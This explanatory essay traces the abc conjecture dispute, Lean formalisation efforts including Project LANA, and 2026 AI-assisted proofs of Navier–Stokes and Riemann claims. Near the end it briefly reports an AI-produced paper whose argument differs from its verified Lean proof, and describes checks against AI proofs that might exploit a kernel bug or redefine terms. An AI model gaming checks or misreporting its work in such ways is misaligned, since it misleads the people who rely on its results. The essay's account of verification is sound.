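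Scholze has not changed his mind. After a journal published the IUT papers, he reviewed them for zbMATH, a database of mathematical literature. A discussion on Physics Forums, *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths*, quotes his verdict that "the argument given for Corollary 3.12 is not a proof". He added that the theory in the papers was clearly insufficient to prove the abc conjecture. According to the same discussion, the database later replaced his review with the papers' abstract.

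### Joshi's repair

Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona thinks both sides are wrong. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete because it needs several different "arithmetic holomorphic structures" (the addition and multiplication in each theatre), and Mochizuki has not shown that more than one exists.

In the example of the plane, one can say precisely how the two rules for multiplying by i differ, because one sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the other sends it to (0, ½). Joshi says that Mochizuki has no comparable way to tell two of his structures apart. He credits Scholze and Stix with noticing the problem first, but says that they then wrongly argued that different structures can't exist. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III*, Joshi (2024) claims to construct such structures and to prove Corollary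 3.12 with them. His model is Teichmüller's classical theory, in which one surface can have many different complex structures. For the abc conjecture, he needs different structures at every prime of a number field and must also deform the field itself.

If Joshi's construction works, Mochizuki was right to insist on distinct copies, and Scholze and Stix were right that the published papers do not provide what the proof needs. But neither side accepts Joshi's work. Mochizuki has compared the preprints to the hallucinations of a language model and says that Joshi has not published in the relevant fields. According to Woit, Scholze also disagrees with Joshi, and the experts Woit has asked are all pessimistic about there being a proof. In 2025 Woit still hoped that Joshi would submit the papers to a reputable journal and that referees would either vouch for the argument or show him where it fails.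 Joshi's papers have not yet settled the dispute, though his criticism of Mochizuki does not depend on whether his own repair succeeds.

### How far an outsider can judge

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Mochizuki confirms that one has to rescale the abstract theta-pilot by the average of the j² to get its true size. He reports that Scholze and Stix questioned only whether the algorithms of Theorem 3.11 had any substance, not the algorithms themselves. He also agrees that the proof fails if one identifies all the copies. The mathematical disagreement is about whether Theorem 3.11, with the copies kept apart, forces the region around the theta-pilot to be at least as large as Corollary 3.12 requires.

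Much of the rest is about competence. Mochizuki wrote that Scholze and Stix had "only a very minimal understanding" of why he introduced his constructions. He also accused them of "profound ignorance" of the elementary theory of heights, because they had used a deep theorem of Faltings to prove a fact with an easy proof. He found a missing condition in their argument, but he accepts the fact itself, and their objection does not depend on how they proved it. Scholze and Stix were much more polite in print, where they thanked their hosts and wrote that Mochizuki had been unable to convince them. Others have been harsher. Woit's post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes the remaining defenders as "a small circle of die-hards".

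None of this helps anyone decide whether the inequality holds. Mochizuki complains that people who cite Scholze and Stix rely on faith in top mathematicians. Those who have not studied the papers do rely on testimony, but so do people who trust the papers because a journal published them.

An outsider can follow the calculation for l = 7 and see that the simplified argument proves nothing. She can also see that the simplified argument is not the one in Mochizuki's papers, so its failure alone does not refute his. But it would take her years of study to judge whether Theorem 3.11 has the consequence he needs.

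She can decide whether the proof has a gap without settling that, because an unjustified step is a gap. For a week, Scholze and Stix asked for the reason behind this step, but they did not get one that convinced them. Joshi, who thinks the strategy can work, also finds the published proof incomplete, and many members of Project LANA, the group trying to formalise the theory, are unsure about the same step. This is good evidence of a gap, and on that evidence the abc conjecture is still open.

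The evidence is weaker for Scholze and Stix's further claim that small changes can't rescue the proof. In the comments on Woit's 2025 post, Timothy Chow points out that if the conjecture is true, no formal method can show that a given text lacks the key ideas for a proof. Mochizuki's supporters could do more to persuade outsiders by working through a case as small as l = 7 and showing, in terms other number theorists can check, why an allowance of about 2d must be enough.

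## Attempts to settle the abc dispute, 2012 to 2026

In November 2012, three months after Mochizuki posted his papers, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil published a blog post titled *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*. She had not found a mistake, but O'Neil (2012) reasoned that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's responsibility. In her view, it would be nice of other mathematicians to try to understand the argument, but they don't have to.

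This is a standard for acceptance more than for correctness. Group theorists were convinced about the quasithin case for two decades without a proof. But O'Neil was right about what IUT lacked, and most later attempts to end the dispute were attempts to supply it.

### Study groups and workshops

An author with a new theory usually travels to lecture on it, as Perelman briefly did in 2003. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, Mochizuki refused to go abroad to lecture, and his theory was hard to learn from the papers alone. They contain pages of cryptic definitions followed by very short proofs, in which he states that the result follows from the definitions. Other people therefore had to organise the teaching.

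The best-known attempt was a workshop at Oxford in December 2015. Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, describes it in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026). Many of the participants were arithmetic geometers, who use geometry to study equations in whole numbers, and they had never worked on IUT. They read Mochizuki's earlier papers and presented them to one another. Kedlaya found this very enlightening, but says it did not lead to a breakthrough in the community's understanding of IUT.

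Starting with the earlier papers was sensible, because other mathematicians accept them and IUT depends on them. But the disputed step comes near the end of the third IUT paper, so someone who had mastered the preparatory material still had hundreds of pages to read before reaching it. In July 2016 Mochizuki's institute in Kyoto held another workshop, where participants could question him in person, but it did not bring wider agreement either. The institute ran more workshops in 2021, and Mochizuki still refers newcomers to the notes and videos.

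A workshop of a week or two was probably too short to produce either agreement or a precise objection. The participants at Oxford had to spend their week on the background, whereas Perelman's readers had known Ricci flow for years and could go straight to what was new.

### The meeting of March 2018

Scholze and Stix's visit to Kyoto in March 2018 was more like de Branges's stay in Leningrad, because a few competent readers could question the author for days. After the visit, anyone who followed the dispute could name the step in question, which had not been true after the workshops, but neither side changed its mind about that step.

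Mathematicians usually settle such questions quickly. In the discussion below *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a commenter called DL says he has pointed out perhaps eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. Typically the author thinks for a couple of days that DL has misunderstood, then agrees that there is a gap, tries for a couple of months to fix it, and withdraws the claim. These examples show how unusual Mochizuki's response is, but they do not justify DL's conclusion that after ten years people should treat IUT as crankery at best. In DL's cases the author could recognise his own argument in the criticism, whereas Mochizuki says that the argument Scholze and Stix criticised is not his.

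There was no second meeting, although Mochizuki says he offered to continue by email, by video or in person. Scholze probably saw little reason to spend another week on the theory. Another commenter in the same discussion quotes him as writing in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work."

The visit also affected people who had not been there. Kedlaya recalls that efforts to understand IUT stalled, partly because progress was slow and partly because many people believed that Scholze and Stix had found a fundamental logical inconsistency. He spent less time on the theory, but stayed in touch with some experts and went to further meetings. He concluded that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication, and so regarded the status of IUT as unresolved. This gives Mochizuki only limited support, because a theory can be free of contradictions and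 still not prove what its author claims.

### Publication in PRIMS

*Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS) accepted the four papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, eight and a half years after Mochizuki released them. Asahi Shimbun's *間違い見つけたら1.4億円 「未来からやって来た数学理論」の正体* calls that wait exceptional. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief, and the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) is his institute at Kyoto University.

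Mochizuki took no part in the decision, which his colleagues Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa announced. Editors routinely step aside when they submit to their own journals, but the people who replaced him worked at the same institute. Both Kashiwara and Tamagawa acknowledged that the theory was difficult. According to Asahi Shimbun, Tamagawa compared it to an extremely elaborate machine that tires the brain and baffles even professional mathematicians. Kashiwara said that new concepts kept appearing.

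In his 2025 report, Mochizuki calls IUT well established, citing its five refereed papers in two international journals and five surveys, four of them published. He says that quite a number of professional mathematicians understand the theory and have verified it countless times. He also points out that Scholze and Stix never published their note in a refereed journal.

He also applies the European Mathematical Society's code of practice to his critics, quoting its rule that mathematicians should claim a new theorem in public only when they believe they can provide full details in a timely manner. O'Neil had held him to much the same principle in 2012. The rule covers people who announce theorems, but Scholze and Stix mainly say that somebody else's proof lacks a step. It applies more strongly to their further claim that small changes cannot rescue the strategy, because they gave no full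 argument for it.

Publication did not persuade the doubters because it added no information about the disputed step. Journals keep referees' reports confidential, so readers learn that the referees were satisfied but not why. For most papers that is enough, because readers can find the reasons in the text. But according to ZEN University's summary of Project LANA's interim report of July 2026, the IUT papers do not clearly explain the derivation of Corollary 3.12. LANA's members, who were trying to formalise the theory with help from one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues, could not find in print what had convinced the referees.

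Other people have also begun to build on the published theory. Spektrum reports that Zhongpeng Zhou, a self-taught mathematician, used Mochizuki's work to shorten one of the most complex proofs in the subject to a single page. This is no evidence that IUT is correct, because the conclusion was already known to be true. Using a theorem normally tests it, since a false theorem will eventually contradict something known, but a new proof of an established theorem can't reveal such a contradiction.

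### Prizes

In July 2023 the Japanese entrepreneur Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars to anyone who could prove that IUT is wrong. A companion prize rewards papers that develop the theory.

The million-dollar prize requires a proof that the theory is wrong, but the main objection is that one step has no justification. Corollary 3.12 might still be true, and somebody might prove it by another route, so Scholze and Stix could be completely right about the gap and still be unable to prove the theory wrong. The offer also puts the burden of proof on the critics, which reverses the responsibility that O'Neil described. If nobody wins the money, outsiders will learn very little, since the few people who could compete would first have to spend a year or more on a theory they expect to fail.

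The awards for new work do not test the theory either, because a jury that rewards progress within IUT has already assumed that such progress is possible. DL complains that the awards have been given for nonsense, while a supporter could say that they help a small field survive.

Kawakami's other support has probably done more to help settle the dispute. In comments published by the ZEN Mathematics Center, Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta thanks him for assembling and supporting Project LANA. That support helped a group of specialists spend more than a year on IUT without having to decide beforehand whether it was right.

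### Mochizuki's plan for Lean

In April 2026 Mochizuki set out a plan to formalise IUT with Yuichiro Hoshi, Go Yamashita and others. It has five stages:

| Stage | What they would formalise |
|---|---|
| 1 | The derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 |
| 2 | The proof of Theorem 3.11, taking the first two IUT papers for granted |
| 3 | The first two papers, taking earlier results for granted |
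| 4 | The earlier results, from 1995 to 2015 |
| 5 | The numerical estimates |

He expects that his own group will have to write the outline code for the first two stages. Many more mathematicians understand the material in the last two stages and, to a lesser extent, the third, so he hopes other groups will do those, perhaps with AI. In April he said the work was still early in the first stage.

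Mochizuki mainly wants to formalise IUT to create a precise record that nobody can misread and that a machine can check in a fraction of a second. Mathematicians who doubt the theory could then see that the argument holds before they commit years to studying it. He also welcomes formalisation as a way to find out whether a proof is correct, which is why most people do it, but this matters less to him because he considers the logic of IUT rather simple. Lean also appeals to him because its results don't depend on anybody's reputation.

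The theory relies on algorithms that turn one kind of mathematical object into another. Mochizuki at first thought that describing them in general would require a formal version of set theory inside Lean. He was surprised to learn that Mathlib had none, though a young researcher, Shogo Saito, had recently written one. After talking to Lean experts, Mochizuki decided that ordinary Lean definitions would be enough for at least the first two stages.

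The code his group has written so far covers only the end of the first stage. Mochizuki splits the derivation of Corollary 3.12 into parts and introduces an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which is not in the papers. Roughly, the result is that the region around the theta-pilot depends only on the data shared across the theta-link and on group-theoretic data from a Hodge theatre. The group-theoretic data can therefore come from the q-pilot's theatre instead. Both pilots then belong to a single number system, where their sizes can be compared. The existing code covers this comparison.

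He calls the code skeletal and says that it needs more detail before the public can use it. A skeleton in Lean treats large parts of a theory as black boxes, with stated inputs and outputs but no contents. What this can establish is easiest to see in Mochizuki's own example of two positive numbers, in which A = 2B stands for the theta-link and 2A ≤ 2B + 1 for what Theorem 3.11 is supposed to provide:

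```lean
theorem toy (A B : ℝ) (link : A = 2 * B)
    (main : 2 * A ≤ 2 * B + 1) : A ≤ 1 := by
  linarith
```

Lean accepts this immediately because the `linarith` command handles simple inequalities. But `link` and `main` are assumptions, and Lean has checked only that the conclusion follows from them, which nobody disputes. The critics want to know why `main` should hold. Formal code for the end of the argument could help a great deal by showing exactly which assumptions the argument relies on, but it would not prove them.

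Mochizuki says that the code came out of attempts to explain IUT to arithmetic geometers who knew Lean thoroughly but IUT only superficially. He found that the discussions, though friendly, reproduced the whole dispute on a small scale, including the "utter hopelessness and frustration". In his account, the code overcame this and recorded the logic of the final part in a way that nobody could deny.

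### Project LANA

Preparations for Project LANA ("Lean for ANAbelian geometry") began in autumn 2023, and the main work started in September 2024. The project now belongs to ZEN University, a Japanese online university that opened in April 2025. The group kept the project's existence secret until 31 March 2026. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, says he had the idea after seeing Johan Commelin and Topaz lead the formalisation of Scholze's theorem on liquid vector spaces.

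Both of them are now core members, together with Kato, Kedlaya and Hoshi, and about seven younger mathematicians also take part. After the liquid project, people had asked Commelin whether Lean should be used on IUT. He said only if Japanese experts in the theory were involved. Hoshi, who had sat beside Mochizuki in the 2018 discussions, took on explaining IUT to the others. The group includes one of the theory's defenders and two people who had worked closely with its best-known critic.

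The members met for intensive sessions in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. Kato stresses that they had to understand the papers before they could translate them into code. According to Topaz, they kept returning to one point, each time with a deeper understanding. By March 2026 they could state it precisely enough to formalise it, but they could not get past it. Hoshi identified this point as the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall" there, which he blamed on his own explanations.

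LANA presented its interim report on 17 July 2026. ZEN University summarises two things that, at least for many of the members, the papers do not make clear:

1. Mochizuki calculates the log-volume of the q-pilot in two ways and calls the calculations "tautologically equivalent". The members do not see how they are equivalent.
2. The algorithm in Theorem 3.11 has several possible outputs. The members do not see how one of them is identified with the data that the input determines.

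The second point probably explains much of the first. If the q-pilot is one of the possible outputs, its volume can't exceed that of the region containing them all, and Corollary 3.12 follows. If it is not, the region's volume gives no information about the q-pilot. Mochizuki's April plan includes a property that seems to address this question, which he calls the "input prime-strip link". It concerns how the data in the algorithm's input are related to the data in its output. He lists it among the ingredients of the final comparison, so it should be one of the first things readers look for when he releases the code.

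LANA has suspended judgment on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture. It does not rule out a mathematical gap, but says that its members may not yet understand the theory deeply enough. It plans to state the open points more exactly, prepare them for translation into Lean and continue its discussions with Mochizuki.

The report is nevertheless the best evidence so far about the disputed step. Mochizuki could say that a week was too short for Scholze and Stix, and that they had simplified the theory before they understood it. That is harder to say of LANA, since Hoshi himself doubts that many people outside the theory's immediate circle have worked on it as seriously or as persistently. Kedlaya, who does not accept that Scholze and Stix found an inconsistency, even offered to use his own standing among arithmetic geometers to promote a positive result. If people this willing to be persuaded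 cannot find the reason for a step after a year of help, the most likely explanation is that nobody has written the reason down. They may still find it, or Hoshi may find a better way to explain it.

The interim report is also hard to reconcile with Mochizuki's claim that his code overcame some mathematicians' doubts. He does not name them, but his description fits several members of LANA. If he means those members, many of them were still unconvinced three months later.

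### Chow's asymmetry

A complete formal proof of the abc conjecture would end the main controversy at once, as Timothy Chow explains in the discussion below *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. If Mochizuki's proof is correct and needs only the usual axioms of set theory and a common assumption about very large sets, anyone who understands it and knows Lean well can formalise it. People might still argue about labels and identified copies, but this would no longer matter, and they would not have to read the proof. In November 2026 the organisation that develops Lean declared full confidence in a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis one day after the proof was announced, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

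A failed attempt to produce a formal proof would not settle the dispute in the same way, because Mochizuki could always say that the people who tried were not competent enough or that Lean was not suitable. Only a formal disproof of the abc conjecture could refute him, and Chow doesn't think anybody believes one exists. Chow writes that, in general, nobody can formally prove that someone who claims to have a proof is bluffing.

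Chow, writing in 2025, was also pessimistic because nobody on Mochizuki's side seemed to consider formalisation both feasible and worthwhile. That has changed, but the asymmetry remains. Chow also imagined someone offering several million dollars for a formal proof of abc. Either someone would produce the proof, or the failure to produce one would eventually make clear even to non-mathematicians that there was nothing to formalise. The second outcome would be a social judgment, and Mochizuki could reject it as he rejects the present one.

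Formalisation can help the critics more than Chow's argument implies, because it can test one precise statement at a time. Suppose LANA and Mochizuki agreed on a formal version of the claim that the q-pilot is among the algorithm's outputs. If the claim were false, someone could prove it false in Lean, even if the abc conjecture is true. Mochizuki also says that the same argument would give false inequalities with higher powers of the theta-pilot. A formal version should therefore contain an assumption that fails for higher powers, and readers could look for it. For the result to count, however, Mochizuki would have to accept the formal version before anyone knew the outcome.

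AI could help with some of this. In 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Axiom says that its agents have formalised the Stacks Project. The later stages of Mochizuki's plan are similar work, because they cover long texts that specialists already understand. The first stage is different because, although agents can fill in details that a text leaves out, LANA's members can't tell from the text what belongs at the disputed step. An AI system might find a justification that they have missed, or prove that the most natural reading of the step is false. It might also prove the abc conjecture in some unrelated way, but that wouldn't settle whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

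Mochizuki hopes that language models connected to Lean will one day write surveys of formalised mathematics without the errors he finds in journalists' articles. They might also spare him from writing his rebuttals by hand.

### What the dispute has left behind

One journal has published a proof of the abc conjecture, but most number theorists still consider the conjecture open. Opinion divides partly along institutional lines. Spektrum wrote in 2025 that people consider the proof correct only in Japan, and that hardly anyone outside a small circle around Mochizuki believes in it. This slightly oversimplifies the split, since Fesenko and Lepage are not Japanese, and LANA, which suspends judgment, belongs to a Japanese university. But Mochizuki's own institute publishes the journal that accepted his papers, and the institute's workshops are the main place to learn the theory. A young mathematician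 who wants to study IUT has to consider how people elsewhere will regard the choice.

Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that hardly any expert will still comment on the dispute, and that both Mochizuki and Stix refuse to speak to journalists. A press officer at Kyoto University told the magazine that people are lucky to get even a refusal. Mochizuki made an exception for Boyd. After Boyd sided with Scholze and Stix, Mochizuki called Boyd's article an outright betrayal and wrote that it had left him in "a state of deep shock".

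Boyd would like people to set the abc claim aside and study the anabelian geometry in the papers. He says that Lepage is not particularly interested in the abc conjecture, and that Mochizuki has said the same of himself on record. This may explain why some mathematicians with no stake in the proof still work with the group in Kyoto.

Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician who has worked at Kyoto University since 2019, is trying to arrange something similar on a larger scale. He is organising a research year in 2027 and 2028 that will bring together specialists from around the world. He finds many IUT concepts helpful, but also wants to talk with a wider group about approaches that do not depend on IUT.

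Its subject goes back to Grothendieck, who wanted to know how much of a space one can recover from a group. For example, the group formed by the loops on a surface distinguishes a ball from a doughnut, although it contains no distances or coordinates. Collas describes the subject as a way to reconcile the continuous with the discrete. Mathematicians can pursue it whether or not Corollary 3.12 is true.

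LANA's members are writing the foundations of anabelian geometry in Lean, and Commelin says that parts of this work are already going into Mathlib. Other mathematicians will be able to use those parts even if the group never gets past the disputed step.

Collas does not expect his research year to be easy, for social as well as mathematical reasons. But the two camps still have some contact. According to a commenter on Woit's blog, Boyd twice mentions in his report that Stix is collaborating with people close to Mochizuki's institute.

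## Proofs by AI in 2026: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

LANA's members can ask Hoshi about IUT, but in 2026 mathematicians began to receive major proofs that AI systems had largely worked out, and they often had nobody to ask about a difficult step. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these two Millennium problems.

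### Can a fluid's speed become infinite?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If u is the velocity at each point, they are

> ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The terms on the right are the effects of pressure, viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and an outside force f, such as stirring. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid doesn't compress. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

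A single number y can show both kinds of behaviour. Suppose it grows at the rate y² − 2y, where y² stands for the way a flow amplifies itself and −2y for friction. If y starts at 1, friction wins and y shrinks towards zero. If it starts at 3, it becomes infinite after about 0.55 units of time. If it starts at 0, it stays there. Now add a steady push of 2, so that the rate is

> y² − 2y + 2 = (y − 1)² + 1.

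This is always at least 1, so y now blows up after about 2.36 units of time even if it starts at 0. Blow-up is therefore easier to prove if one can choose the force.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI resolved a version of the problem in which an external force acts on the fluid. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem allows this. A proof that flows stay smooth may assume there is no force, while a proof of the opposite may use a smooth force that fades quickly enough. The prize also doesn't depend on what happens after the blow-up. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) explains that people usually present the Clay problem as a choice between permanent smoothness and the formation of a singularity, whether or not the later motion is unique. So if OpenAI's force meets Fefferman's conditions,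 the result answers the prize question, but not whether flows stay smooth without an external force.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced an answer to that question on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof. Understanding AI calls their result stronger than OpenAI's. It relies on a property of the unforced equations. If a flow obeys them, so does a copy of half the size that moves twice as fast, and everything in the copy takes a quarter of the time. Suppose a flow could turn into such a copy of itself after one second. The copy would do the same after a quarter of a second, the next copy after a sixteenth, and so on. The whole sequence would take

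> 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds,

and by then the speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as one of the routes that people expected to work. One finds an approximate flow of this kind numerically, then proves that an exact one exists close to it.

Human mathematicians had also done groundwork for the September results. Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted three theorems about forced fluids a few hours before OpenAI's announcement, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Both groups had checked their theorems in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) remarks that Lean had become a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing an explanation that others can follow. Buckmaster held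 back a further result, about fluids with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished checking it.

Tao had worried about this sort of race, and on 3 September he published a series of posts that used Navier–Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could harm a field. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his concern that a company might run the whole search internally with enormous computing power and keep the process private, which would solve the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI did publish a written proof, so readers had more to work with than in Tao's scenario.

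### A paper and a Lean proof that differ

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Anders Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code does not confirm that paper, although readers had naturally assumed it did. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the three show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

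For example, suppose a paper claims that n² + n is always even because n² and n are both even. The reason is wrong, since both are odd when n = 3, but the theorem is true. An AI system formalising the paper may instead use the fact that n² + n = n(n + 1) and that one of two consecutive integers must be even. Lean would correctly accept this proof of the theorem, but that does not show whether the paper's own argument is valid.

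Hansen's finding therefore affects what people can learn from OpenAI's theorem, but doesn't make the theorem doubtful. The paper gives an argument that no machine has confirmed, and the argument that Lean did confirm has no explanation. Hales and his colleagues avoided this in Flyspeck by writing the book and the formal proof together and revising one whenever the other changed. An AI system that only has to pass Lean's check doesn't need to make its paper match the formal proof.

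### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published several hundred more mathematical manuscripts at once. Mathematicians now call the event "The Drop", according to Understanding AI. The Next Web counted 722 papers, Understanding AI gives 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine, as summarised by Torres, gives 377 results. The counts probably differ partly because one result can take several papers. That would not explain the difference of more than 300 between the two counts of results, so it seems safest to speak of hundreds.

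Most of the 377 came from a single prompt. Buzzard wrote on 12 November that many of them had not yet gone through the full set of tests for a Lean proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that several AI results have had to be withdrawn, but so far none that had a Lean certificate.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The zeta function is the sum

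> ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For instance, ζ(2) is π²/6, or about 1.64. Leonhard Euler found that one gets the same value by multiplying the terms 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for all the primes p, and this is why the function contains information about primes. The sum makes sense only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but in 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis concerns the other zeros:

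Every other zero of the zeta function has real part ½.

Aaronson compares the primes to a random set that includes each whole number x with probability 1/ln x. The number of members up to n would typically differ from its expected value by about √n. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of real primes stays roughly this close to its expected value. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion numbers and is off by only 38,262. The square root of a trillion is a million, and the exact bound that follows from the hypothesis is about 1.1 million.

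Zeros off the line would allow larger errors. A zero with real part ¾ would make the formula wrong by roughly the ¾ power of n, which is a billion instead of a million when n is a trillion. OpenAI's October release already included a proof that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. Aaronson thinks this result had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have.

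The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about related functions. The simplest of these, Dirichlet L-functions, show how primes are divided among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … and 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

### Alpöge's announcement

Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note on his website, with Lean code in 14 archive files but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the files counted 175,187 modules, about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The main theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, and four other theorems give the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions.

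Alpöge wrote in the note that he had published the proof only in Lean because it would be inappropriate to post an unreadable mass of "slop". A footnote added that he had tried to produce a written version anyway, for amusement, and had "hit 250,000+ pages". Many newspapers reported this as the length of the proof, but the figure is unreliable. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he wrote on 23 November that the remark about a written version had been a joke, and apologised for the confusion.

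Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's admission in the note that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He relied on Claude's summary for the parts it had worked out, and warned that his account of them "might make zero sense". He said he steered the work towards the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

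The note includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi identifies the first entry as a method that OpenAI announced on 6 October. In August, Anthropic had published a smaller result by Claude on the zeros of the zeta function, and Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, had studied how it related to earlier work. Alpöge announced the new theorem before he had studied how it related to earlier work.

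He did so one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing horrible and said the cynical explanation was false. Outsiders cannot know whether that is true, but it does not affect whether the proof is correct, which anyone can check by running the code.

### The idea behind the proof

Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov had proved a similar statement about the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. One version of his method starts with a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. The polynomial (x − 1)³, for example, is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then

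> mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. For a given degree, more repetitions at each solution give a tighter bound.

To test for repeated zeros one differentiates, since (x − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 1. This fails for whole numbers, because one can't differentiate the number 12. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetitions with a chain of theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function belonging to one group into a function belonging to another. The chain's length depends on how many primes one wants to control. In the von Mangoldt sum, each power of a prime p counts as ln p. Up to 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the sum is

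> 3 ln 2 + 2 ln 3 + ln 5 + ln 7 ≈ 7.83.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the sum up to X never differs from X by much more than √X. Claude proposed using about √X lifts, or a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the argument as a conflict between divisibility and size. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and smaller than 1,000 must be zero. The real argument requires far more elaborate objects, built from elliptic curves and theta functions, but divisibility plays the role in it that repeated zeros played in Stepanov's.

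*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the next steps. The arithmetic part of the proof gives an upper limit, only slightly larger than √x, on how far certain sums over primes can rise. The limit holds throughout stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would repeatedly push the sums up to about x^0.6, eventually exceeding the limit. So no zero lies to the right of the line. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so none lies to the left either. This last part is standard, and almost all the difficulty is in establishing the limit.

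### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published a post on how to judge a Lean proof by an AI system. He recommended four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them in this order and expressed full confidence in the proof.

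The formal statement was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on adding it to Mathlib, where it reads

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Excluding 1 is only a precaution. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined, but Mathlib gives the zeta function a value of about −0.98 at 1, not zero. Experts had vetted this statement before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

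A sceptic may still wonder whether `riemannZeta` is really the zeta function. Volunteers provided some further evidence by combining the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but does not involve complex numbers. Under this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n greater than 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). For 10,080, the sum of the divisors is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877.

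ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that compiling the proof took 21 hours on a powerful cloud computer. Dozens of people compiled it, found no errors and obtained identical copies of the raw proof.

Buzzard asks whether the code proves the theorem as stated, because code can compile and still prove something else. Somewhere in the 175,187 files, a program could have redefined a familiar term in a way that made the hypothesis trivial. The volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Members of the Lean community had recommended such files because they make clear what must be proved. Two tools, including Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in the file exactly. Other checks showed that the archive's copy of Mathlib was unaltered and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, with no placeholders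 for missing steps.

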